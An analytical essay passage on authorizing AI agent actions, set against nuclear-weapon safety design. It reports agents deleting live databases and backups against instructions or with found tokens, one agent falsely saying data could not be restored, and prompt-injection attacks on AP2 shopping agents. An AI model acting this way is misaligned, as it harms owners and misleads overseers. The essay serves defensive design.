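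*Provable Authority* (2026) proposes a stricter method. The system reserves the amount against limits on each transaction and on the total, in a single step that no other request can interrupt. It then issues a credential that works only once. In the example, the first order would reserve $80 and the second would fail because only $20 remained. This is closer to how a stronglink tracks its own progress. However, one wrong decision by the agent could still spend the whole $80.

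### Damage done with valid credentials

In July 2025 an AI coding agent from the company Replit deleted the live database of an application that the investor Jason Lemkin was building with it, although he had told it to make no further changes. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent also wrongly reported that nobody could restore the data. Lemkin's instruction was only text for the agent to read. The database could not enforce it and accepted the deletion because the agent's access was valid. Replit responded by separating the databases that agents use during development from live ones.

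A similar failure interrupted an Amazon cloud service for 13 hours in December 2025. The Financial Times reported that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, had deleted and recreated the environment it was working on. Amazon disputed that the AI was to blame and called the cause a user error, saying an engineer had broader access than expected. Both accounts can be true, since an agent with narrower access could not have deleted the environment. Amazon introduced mandatory peer review for access to live systems, which resembles the two-person rule for nuclear weapons.

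In April 2026 Jer Crane, the founder of the software company PocketOS, reported that a coding agent had deleted the company's live database and its backups in nine seconds. The agent was working on a test system when it ran into a problem with a credential. It found a token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but the hosting service, Railway, accepted it for deletions too. This was a case of pre-storage, because a usable means of authorization was in a file where the agent could find it. Asking people first would have helped only if Railway had required their approval, since the agent already had everything it needed to delete the volume.

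These cases help explain how agents cause damage, but they are poor evidence of how often it happens, because nobody has counted the tasks that agents finish safely and companies may not publicize their accidents. Stronger signatures or longer tokens would have made no difference in any of these cases.

*AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* (Bhushan, 2026) describes a cybersecurity challenge that the UK AI Security Institute ran 122 times with several models. In 10 of the runs, or about 8 percent, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. In one, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. The agents did not break out of their test environment, and Bhushan concludes that they were able to do more than their operators had meant to authorize. These tests do not give a rate for everyday work, because agents doing a hacking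 exercise are more likely to attack something than agents managing a calendar. The account also does not show that any of the agents misused a credential.

### The confused deputy

The computer scientist Norm Hardy described a closely related problem in 1988. A company's compiler, a program that translates code, had permission to write in the system's own directory so that it could record usage statistics. The billing records were in the same directory. A user who had no permission to change them told the compiler to save some debugging output and gave the name of the billing file, so the compiler overwrote the bills. Hardy called the compiler a "confused deputy," a program that misuses its legitimate authority on someone else's instructions.

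The operating system identified the compiler and its permissions correctly, but it had no way to detect that the compiler was using its own authority for a user's purpose. Hardy's remedy was to have the user give the compiler both the file's name and permission to write to it. The compiler would then use that permission when saving the output.

An AI agent that reads email and can also send payments is in the same position as the compiler. If a stranger's message causes it to pay an invoice, the bank receives a valid request from an authorized agent. Hardy's remedy is harder to apply here because a language model processes its owner's instructions and the stranger's message together, and the resulting request doesn't reliably show which of them caused it. Designers can instead withhold the payment credential from an agent that reads strangers' messages, or require the owner to authorize each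 payee.

### Signed limits against planted text

In *Whispers of Wealth*, Debi, Zhu and Gupta (2026) ran an early test of whether AP2's mandates protect users when a merchant plants misleading text in a product description. They built an AP2 shopping agent with the model Gemini 2.5 Flash and repeatedly asked it for outdoor basketball shoes. With normal descriptions, the agent never ranked an irrelevant product first. When a description contained a planted instruction, the agent ranked the attacker's product first in all ten trials, although only six of those results clearly contradicted the user's request. In another ten trials, a malicious user tried to get other people's data and succeeded twice. The tests used one shopping task and one model, so they show that the attacks are possible but not how often they would succeed.

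A larger study used Google's own sample software for version 0.2. Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, tried three kinds of planted text on the inexpensive Gemini models associated with the samples:

| What the planted text caused | Scenarios | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The agent looked up another user's payment details | 50 | 90% |
| The cart differed from the products on display | 50 | 56% |
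| The agent chose a costlier product because of a false claim | 90 | 73.3% |

The researchers had reworded the planted text over several rounds to make it more effective. With the first wording, the success rates for the top two rows were only 32 and 14 percent. The rates measure what the agent did, not how many buyers would have approved the result.

The third attack is especially hard to stop because it contains no instruction. The text may say, for example, that the cheaper product has been discontinued and replaced by the expensive one. The agent then recommends a real product at its displayed price, so every signature is valid and the cart matches the listing. The attack's success rate ranged from 23.3 to 73.3 percent across 17 Google models, and was 41.1 percent on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 1.2 percent on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. A model can therefore learn to check such claims, but a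 payment company verifying a mandate cannot assume that the agent checked them.

Louck and colleagues also tried the attack on Google's consumer assistant. The assistant rejected the false claim in all eight trials when they pasted it into the chat, but followed it in all twelve trials when the assistant retrieved it from a web page. Without the claim, the assistant never recommended the more expensive product.

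The sample agent in the main tests left the list of limits in its mandates empty, so the mandates passed every check of those limits. When the researchers applied AP2's own limits to altered purchases from 27 models, the results were much better. A list of permitted payees rejected all 634 attempts to redirect the money. A price ceiling set at the requested price rejected all 534 inflated prices and all 567 switches to a costlier product, although a higher ceiling could have let the switches through. It accepted all 597 purchases with an unrequested item because their totals had not changed.

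Signed limits therefore work when they cover the mistake that occurs. The people who write them have to decide in advance which mistakes matter, much as weapon analysts must decide which accidents are credible. Sandia avoided that problem for the channel by choosing a signal that didn't require a list of possible faults. AP2 has no equivalent, because a bad purchase can look exactly like a good one.

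Louck and colleagues propose two more checks. The first compares the cart with the listing that the agent displayed. In their tests, it stopped the second kind of attack without rejecting any legitimate carts, but it stopped none of the 68 successful attacks of the third kind they tried it on, because those carts matched the listing. The second requires the user to confirm when the agent chooses a product that costs more than the cheapest match. It flagged all 68 attacks, because each involved a costlier product. It also interrupted 16 of 24 legitimate purchases in which the costlier product was the right choice. In the other eight, the user had stated a budget, so the system did not need confirmation.

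*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) covers the whole protocol. It lists 48 threats to version 0.2 and rates eight as high risk in at least one of five types of deployment. No complete public deployment existed to test, so the researchers built their own and demonstrated attacks covering all eight. The ratings depend on judgments about severity, not on measured rates of harm. The researchers note that a marketplace can hide the real seller from the user, who may approve a mandate for the marketplace while another company supplies the goods. They also found that several agents working together could present the same authorization at the same time.

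### Bybit

Approval by several people on separate devices also depends on what those people see. On February 21, 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit, then the largest cryptocurrency theft. The US Federal Bureau of Investigation attributed it to North Korea. Bybit kept the cryptocurrency in a wallet that required signatures from several people, each using a hardware device that protected a private key.

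The thieves got a fraudulent transaction signed without stealing those keys. They had compromised the computer of a developer at Safe, which supplied Bybit's wallet software, and used this access to alter the web page where Bybit's staff prepared transactions. The page showed a routine transfer between the exchange's own wallets, but the data sent to the hardware devices would give the thieves control of the wallet. The devices did not display this data in a way that made the change obvious, and the staff signed it. The signatures were genuine, so the blockchain carried out the transaction.

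Requiring several signatures, like fitting a weapon with two stronglinks, helps much less when one cause can defeat them all. Bybit's signers relied on the same web page, so a convincing false display could mislead all of them.

A better device would interpret the transaction and display its effect without relying on the web page. This is fairly easy for a payment, which has an amount and a payee, but much harder for an AI agent's actions. Even if a device displayed every line of a program that an agent is trying to install, the approver might not know what the program would do.

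### How carefully people review requests

Even an accurate display helps only if people read it. In 2008, Mohammed AlZomai and colleagues tested this with a simulated online bank that texted customers the destination account before each transfer. The researchers sometimes changed the account number, as an attacker might. The false transfers still went through 21 percent of the time when five or more digits were wrong, and 61 percent of the time when only one was. Participants had the correct information on a separate device and only had to compare two numbers. But none of their own money was at risk, so real customers might be more careful.

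Lists of permissions do worse. In 2012 Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues found that only 17 percent of participants paid attention to the permissions Android displayed before they installed an application. In their online survey of 308 users, 3 percent correctly answered all three questions about what the permissions meant. Permission requests on phones have since changed, but the OAuth consent page is still a list of permissions that people see when they are trying to do something else.

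AI agents can also generate far more approval requests than a bank or a phone. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93 percent of requests. Most of these requests may have been reasonable, so the figure does not prove that users were careless. However, a person who approved everything without reading it would have made the same choice 93 percent of the time. Routine approvals therefore give users little practice in spotting a bad request.

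In a separate analysis of Claude Code, Anthropic found that new users let the agent proceed automatically in about 20 percent of sessions, while people who had used it for about 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of its turns compared with 5 percent for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in. That may be sensible for supervising document edits, but it gives little protection against an action that takes seconds and cannot be undone.

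Repeated requests can also wear people down. In September 2022 an attacker who had a contractor's password for Uber's systems kept trying to log in, and each attempt sent an approval request to the contractor's phone. The contractor eventually accepted one. A stronglink would have locked after the first wrong input, but the login system kept sending requests. Limiting the number of requests would help, as would sending them only for dangerous or irreversible actions. Louck and colleagues similarly ask for confirmation only of unexpected spending, though they acknowledge that this still depends on the user reading the request.

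### Human control of nuclear weapons

The United States, Britain and France stated in 2022 that they would maintain human control over all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions to use nuclear weapons. The United States repeated the commitment in its Nuclear Posture Review later that year. On November 16, 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, the first time the United States and China had made such a statement together.

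The Lima statement covers only the decision itself, while the earlier commitment by the three Western powers also covers the information behind the decision and the steps that carry it out. The Lima statement did not define human control or provide any way to check compliance. Russia was not a party to either statement.

The annual US defense act, which became law in December 2024, states as policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the checking of messages from commanders and the principle of "requiring positive human actions" to carry out a President's decision. A year later, the United Nations General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command systems. The United States and Russia both voted against it, which shows that the main nuclear powers have not agreed on international rules. The US vote was not a rejection of human control, which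 was already US policy.

Officials describe AI mainly as a way to handle information. In October 2024 General Anthony Cotton, who then led the US forces responsible for nuclear weapons, said AI could process data faster and improve commanders' decisions but must never make those decisions for them. Older kinds of automation already have a larger role. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) reports that many countries had automated parts of early warning, command and missile targeting. Most of these systems follow rules written by people and perform badly in situations the rules do not cover.

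No public source shows an AI system that can send a unique signal to a nuclear weapon, but public evidence is limited because much about nuclear command systems is secret. Such a system would be difficult to build without breaking US Air Force rules, which require that the signal's pattern be physically unavailable until needed and that software receive two distinct human affirmations.

An AI system could also influence a launch without sending anything to the weapon. If it misread sensor data and reported an attack, a President might give a genuine order, and every code and signal that followed would be correct. Horowitz and colleagues warn about automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of using one's own judgment. They also argue that automation could make nuclear operations safer by giving leaders more time to decide. In 2019 they considered machine learning too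 immature to use in nuclear operations without human control. AI systems have improved greatly since then, but automation bias remains a danger because people may check a system less carefully when it is usually right.

In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had to assess the report within minutes, without confirmation from ground radar. He judged it a false alarm, partly because a real attack would probably have involved many more missiles. The system had registered sunlight reflected from clouds as missile launches.

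## Whether cryptographic authorization only relocates trust

The satellite warning that Petrov received in 1983 was false, but a digital signature on it would have been valid, because the warning came from the satellite system and nobody had altered it on the way. Checking its origin could not have exposed the error.

An order that starts with an AI system can be genuine and wrong in the same way. Combined with the incompatibility principle, this gives an argument that cryptographic authorization only relocates trust:

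1. A valid signature shows that somebody or something used a particular key on particular data. It does not show that a responsible person meant the action.
2. An AI system may hold the key, trigger its use, or influence what the approver sees.
3. If a hazard can get somebody to send the correct signal, the signal is not incompatible with that hazard.
4. Trust therefore moves to whoever stores the key, designs the display, approves the request and sets the limits.

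This argument is largely right, but it is doubtful that cryptographic authorization only relocates trust, because some places to put trust are much easier to check than others. Cryptography also stops forgers, which the unique signal was never meant to do.

### Signing more than the request

Long before the Bybit theft, *Ten Risks of PKI* (Ellison and Schneier, 2000) asked who is really using a private key. Public-key infrastructure (PKI) is the system of certificates that ties keys to names. The paper warned that even a well-protected signing device may sign something its owner did not intend if malicious software controls the computer that sends it requests.

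They also objected to how vendors used the word "non-repudiation." To cryptographers it meant that nobody could forge the signature. Vendors used it to make a legal claim, that the key's owner could not deny having signed. Under laws in Utah and Washington at the time, the owner of a key with an approved certificate was responsible for whatever anyone signed with that key. Credit card customers had more protection, since they could dispute a telephone order and the merchant then had to prove that the customer had placed it.

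*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), a survey of 89 sources, distinguishes proof that a key's holder signed something from proof that a person understood and intended the specific effect. Signatures reliably provide the first, but the second remains an open problem because a person approves a general goal and a model then turns it into particular actions. The survey concludes that this gap "cannot be solved by more cryptography." It suggests asking a person before consequential actions, or proving that an action must fall within the original instruction. Such a proof would need a much more precise instruction than people usually give.

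Defenders of cryptographic methods can answer that a signature or proof can cover much more than the request itself. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (Fernández-Fernández, 2026) proposes a proof that ties together the agent, the exact request, the circumstances and the policy the request must satisfy. In *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026), a gateway between the agent and its tools uses a certificate of what the user seems to want to block actions that do not fit. For instance, if the user asks for a summary of unpaid invoices, an agent that normally has permission to pay them could not do so during that task. The gateway can only narrow permissions, so misreading the user's intent never gives the agent a power it did not already have.

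But a misreading can still let the wrong action through, and the gateway's designers acknowledge that the agent is confined to the user's request only if the certificate is sound. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) describes a related scheme, using the example of a payment to a named recipient. The scheme can detect if someone later changes the recipient, but not if the software chose the wrong one originally.

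Anyone can check afterwards whether a payment stayed under a limit, but Bhatia and Neuman (2026) argue in *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* that nobody can definitively confirm whether it matched what the user wanted, because intent has no formal definition and feedback mostly measures what people will tolerate. They therefore object to the name of Verifiable Intent, a standard that Mastercard and Google released in early 2026, although they find its cryptography sound. The standard binds the amount, the merchant and the time window, and is not presented as enforcing the user's free-text instructions.

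They overstate the difficulty in easy cases, since a customer who asked for gold sneakers can tell that black ones are wrong. But the verifier has to detect the error before the payment goes through, and the customer usually notices it afterward.

Signatures can also be useful without proving intent. *How to Count AIs* (2026) discusses a legal entity, the "A-corp," that would sign everything its AI agents do. Investigators could use the signature on a wire transfer to trace it to a human principal, and courts could assign responsibility without deciding whether "the same" AI had acted throughout. This would give people a reason to supervise their agents, though it would not stop a harmful action under way. Many organizations cannot yet trace all their agents' actions to a person, which is a reason for more signing. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* cites a 2026 survey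 in which only 28 percent could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor in all their systems.

### Keeping the key away from the agent

Designers can keep the key out of the agent's reach. *AI Identity* (2026) describes "token vaults," which store credentials and give the agent only a reference to them. In one version, the vault makes each outside request itself, so an attacker who breaks into the agent finds no usable credentials. A separate standard sends approval requests directly from the login provider to the user's registered device. Both methods restore some of the separation that Sandia wanted between the source of a signal and the rest of the system.

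However, if an agent sends the vault a mistaken request, the result is the same as if the agent held the key. Keeping the key from the agent prevents harm only if the vault or the approver sometimes rejects requests, and rejecting the right ones requires information about what each request will do.

People who approve an agent's actions often don't know what those actions will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and finds that inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had let the agent proceed without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains. These figures do not give a failure rate for human review, because nobody reports the bad requests that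 users caught.

Even a clear description of an action may not be enough for an approver to judge it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the necessary information may lie outside the action. Suppose an agent copies customer records into a report and, an hour later, asks to email the report to a supplier. An approver who sees only the email request has little reason to refuse.

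Companies can ask people for approval less often by using a sandbox, which confines an agent to certain files and connections and lets it work freely within those limits. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports Anthropic's finding that a sandbox cut approval prompts in Claude Code by 84 percent. The paper also finds that every method in commercial use either widens what the agent can do without asking or depends on something like a correctly configured sandbox. Trust then moves again, to whoever configures the sandbox. This still seems a clear improvement, because an engineer can test a sandbox by trying to open a forbidden file, and no test that simple can show whether a person will be paying attention.

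### Three senders

A hypothetical dam has a floodgate that opens only for a correct order. Lightning might put electrical noise on the control line. An impostor who wants to flood the valley might reach the line but have no key. A clerk at the water company, who has everything needed to send a proper order, might misread the date on an instruction and fill in the release form correctly but a day early.

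| Sender | If the gate needs a unique signal | If the gate needs a signature |
|---|---|---|
| **Electrical noise** | Almost certainly fails | Almost certainly fails, provided the verifier still works |
| **Impostor without the key** | Succeeds, because the pattern is public | Fails, unless the impostor steals the key, breaks the algorithm or gets around the verifier |
| **Mistaken clerk** | Succeeds | Succeeds |

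Like the clerk, an AI agent that makes a mistake usually sends a well-formed request with a valid credential, as the agents that deleted live databases did. If an agent makes 10,000 requests a week and gets one in 10,000 wrong, it will send about one wrong but valid request a week, however long the key is.

Almost any check will reject the garbage that software sends when it crashes. A signature will also stop an agent that attempts something its credentials do not allow, which a published pattern would not. But this protection lasts only while every usable key is out of the agent's reach. The agent at PocketOS gained valid credentials when it found a token in an unrelated file. A deceptive AI system would be worse, because it would word its requests so that a supervisor would sign them.

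It may seem too strict to fail a signature on the incompatibility test merely because an erring AI *could* obtain one. Sandia's designers use trajectory stronglinks even though some accidents can trigger their signal. The test should depend on how often such failures happen, and an agent might get approval for something harmful only very rarely.

This is a fair objection, and it makes incompatibility a matter of degree. Engineers can calculate the odds that simple kinds of fault will produce a unique signal, but nobody has a comparable way to estimate how often an agent will make a well-formed bad request. Unlike lightning, an agent can also respond to the barrier itself. If its request is refused, it may try a different tool, credential or wording until something works.

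### When one mistake passes every approval

Organizations usually guard against clerical mistakes by requiring separate approvals. Citibank required three people to approve its wire transfers, but in 2020 all three approved one of the largest mistaken payments in banking history.

On August 11, according to BTW Media, the bank should have paid about $7.8 million in interest to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon and kept about $894 million of principal inside the bank. Instead, it sent out the principal as well, to 315 accounts. *When Six Eyes Just Aren't Enough*, an account by the law firm Cadwalader, explains that the software sent every payment out of the bank unless staff overrode this default by filling in three fields. One employee entered the payment, another checked it and a third approved it, all believing that one field was enough. The final warning did not show the total or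 indicate that the principal would leave the bank.

If all three of them had signed cryptographically, their signatures would have been valid. Suppose three reviewers each miss one mistaken payment in 100. If they miss independently, only one mistaken payment in a million gets past all three. But if half of each reviewer's misses come from a misleading screen that fools everyone, about one in 200 gets past all three, and adding more reviewers would barely change that. Companies that use AI systems as reviewers face the same problem, because three copies of one model may well make the same mistake about the same document.

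Judge Jesse Furman, who tried the case, is quoted in Banking Dive as saying that the three-person check had obviously failed this time, but that the unprecedented nature of the mistake suggested it generally worked. That is plausible. Three people are good at catching a slip that only one of them makes, such as a mistyped digit, but much worse at catching a misunderstanding they share. A screen showing that $894 million was about to leave the bank would probably have helped more than a fourth reviewer.

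Citibank also had a remedy that many agents' owners will lack, because a court can order people to return money but can't undo a physical action such as releasing water from a dam. Furman ruled in February 2021 that the lenders could keep the money they had not returned. Claims Journal's *Citigroup Wins Appeal Over Mistaken $500 Million Revlon Wire Transfer* (2022) reports that an appeals court reversed this in September 2022, partly because the debt was not due for another three years.

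### Where the unique signal puts its trust

The unique signal relocates trust too, from the channel to the source device, the stronglink and the operator. Spray and Cooper warn that carelessness with the source could undermine all the other safety work. A method should therefore be judged by how much engineers can find out about the things it shifts trust to, not by the mere fact that it shifts trust.

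Testers can learn a great deal about a stronglink because it has one job and measurable physical limits. A good key store is fairly close in this respect, because it is a small device and testers can check whether it reveals its key or signs without a button press. Those tests do not show whether the requests it signs are sensible. A human reviewer has to judge that, and the reviewer is the hardest part to analyze because people's error rates vary with the screen, the workload and the time of day.

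Weapon crews are also human, but their task is easier. The signal has one meaning, which they know in advance, and they expect to send it only on a separate order. Someone supervising an AI agent may have to judge dozens of different requests a day.

Checking equipment also has limits. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, showed this by changing a compiler so that it added a secret password whenever it compiled the login program. A second change made the compiler insert both changes whenever it compiled a new version of itself, so they would persist even if Thompson deleted every trace of them from the source code. A verifier with flawless source code might likewise accept a forged signature if it was built with a compromised compiler. Thompson concluded that people cannot trust code they did not totally create themselves, and that tricks at lower levels, such as a processor's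 built-in instructions, would be even harder to find.

David A. Wheeler later set out a countermeasure in a PhD dissertation. A tester compiles the suspect compiler's source code with an unrelated compiler, then uses the result to compile the same source again. If the suspect compiler has not been tampered with, the final product should match it bit for bit. To pass this test, an attacker would have to corrupt both compilers. Proofs about machine code, like those for Signal, can remove the need to trust the compiler, though not the processor. Something must always be trusted, but it can be made much smaller. A stronglink largely avoids Thompson's problem because it relies on steel teeth rather than compiled code.

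### Software that lacks what it needs to act

Sandia has applied similar reasoning to ordinary processors. *Secure Embedded System Design Methodologies for Military Cryptographic Systems* (McGovney, 2016) contrasts "access control" with "enablement." Under access control, the system already has the information it needs to perform the action, and a check controls whether the action is allowed, so a fault that skips the check lets the action proceed. Under enablement, the system lacks some of that information and must get it from outside.

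In the accompanying paper, McGovney and Jensen give the example of a device with two processors that has to switch on one output line by writing the number 1 to a 16-bit register:

1. The designers scramble that number with a hash of a password and a phrase unique to each processor. Each processor stores its own scrambled version, and neither stores the password.
2. When the password arrives, each processor repeats the hash and recovers the number.
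3. A simple circuit compares the two results. It passes them on if every bit matches. Otherwise it clears the outputs and locks until someone resets the system.

Engineers can then assume that the software will fail. If a fault runs the output routine with a wrong password, the processors produce unrelated numbers, which match about once in 65,536 tries, or about once in 4.3 billion with a 32-bit register. These odds apply only to faults that use the scrambled data. A fault that wrote the number 1 directly to both registers would get through. A longer and less regular sequence of outputs would therefore be safer, and the design allows one.

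*Command Interleaving for Environment Induced Fault Mitigation in High Consequence Embedded Software* (Williams, 2026) extends the idea to operations that must happen at most once, such as opening the outer door of a space station's airlock. The operation requires three messages: a person's authorization, sensor evidence that conditions are right, and a command to start. They must come from at least two independent sources, and they carry data that the hardware needs to finish the operation. Williams forbids storing the authorization code or comparing it with a stored copy, because a single wrong branch in the program after the comparison could open the door. Every new attempt needs fresh authorization. Williams analyzes the system's possible states and argues that two independent faults caused by the environment could not complete the operation, but reports no physical tests.

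These designs are good evidence that cryptographic authorization does more than relocate trust. A cryptographic key could supply the missing information, and most of the trust would then rest on a small circuit that engineers can analyze and test, instead of on a large program. However, Williams excludes cyber attacks and the misuse of trusted channels, and an erring agent may well be misusing a trusted channel. If the agent reports the sensor readings, relays the person's authorization and issues the command, all three messages come from the same source.

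### What the closest equivalent would require

Take an AI agent that manages a company's data, and suppose that the company wants to protect its last backup from deletion. To come close to incompatibility, the arrangement would have to meet these conditions:

- The storage system cannot delete the backup without information that neither it nor the agent has.
- Two people supply this information from separate devices, for this deletion only. The agent cannot control the devices, obtain the information or change the storage system's program.
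- Both people learn what they are about to delete from somewhere other than the agent, and preferably from two different places.
- The part that blocks the deletion is simple enough to test thoroughly, and locks after a wrong input until someone resets it by hand.
- Refusing is safe.

Refusing is safe here because an undeleted backup does little harm, but many tasks have no such safe state. Bhatia and Neuman describe an agent that pays a holding deposit on an apartment and then deals with the letting agency's own agent, which demands biometric data and a full bank history. A security monitor correctly stops the process, and the user loses the deposit. They suggest that a system's caution should depend mainly on whether people can reverse the action. Reversibility also seems a good way to choose which actions deserve two people's attention, since nobody could give that much care to everything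 an agent does.

Even under these conditions, the agent could persuade people. If it wrongly claims that a newer backup exists, they can check. But if the reason for an action rests on an analysis that only the AI system can perform, they have nothing independent to check and will probably follow its recommendation. Two people would then supply the missing information from separate devices and authorize the mistaken action.
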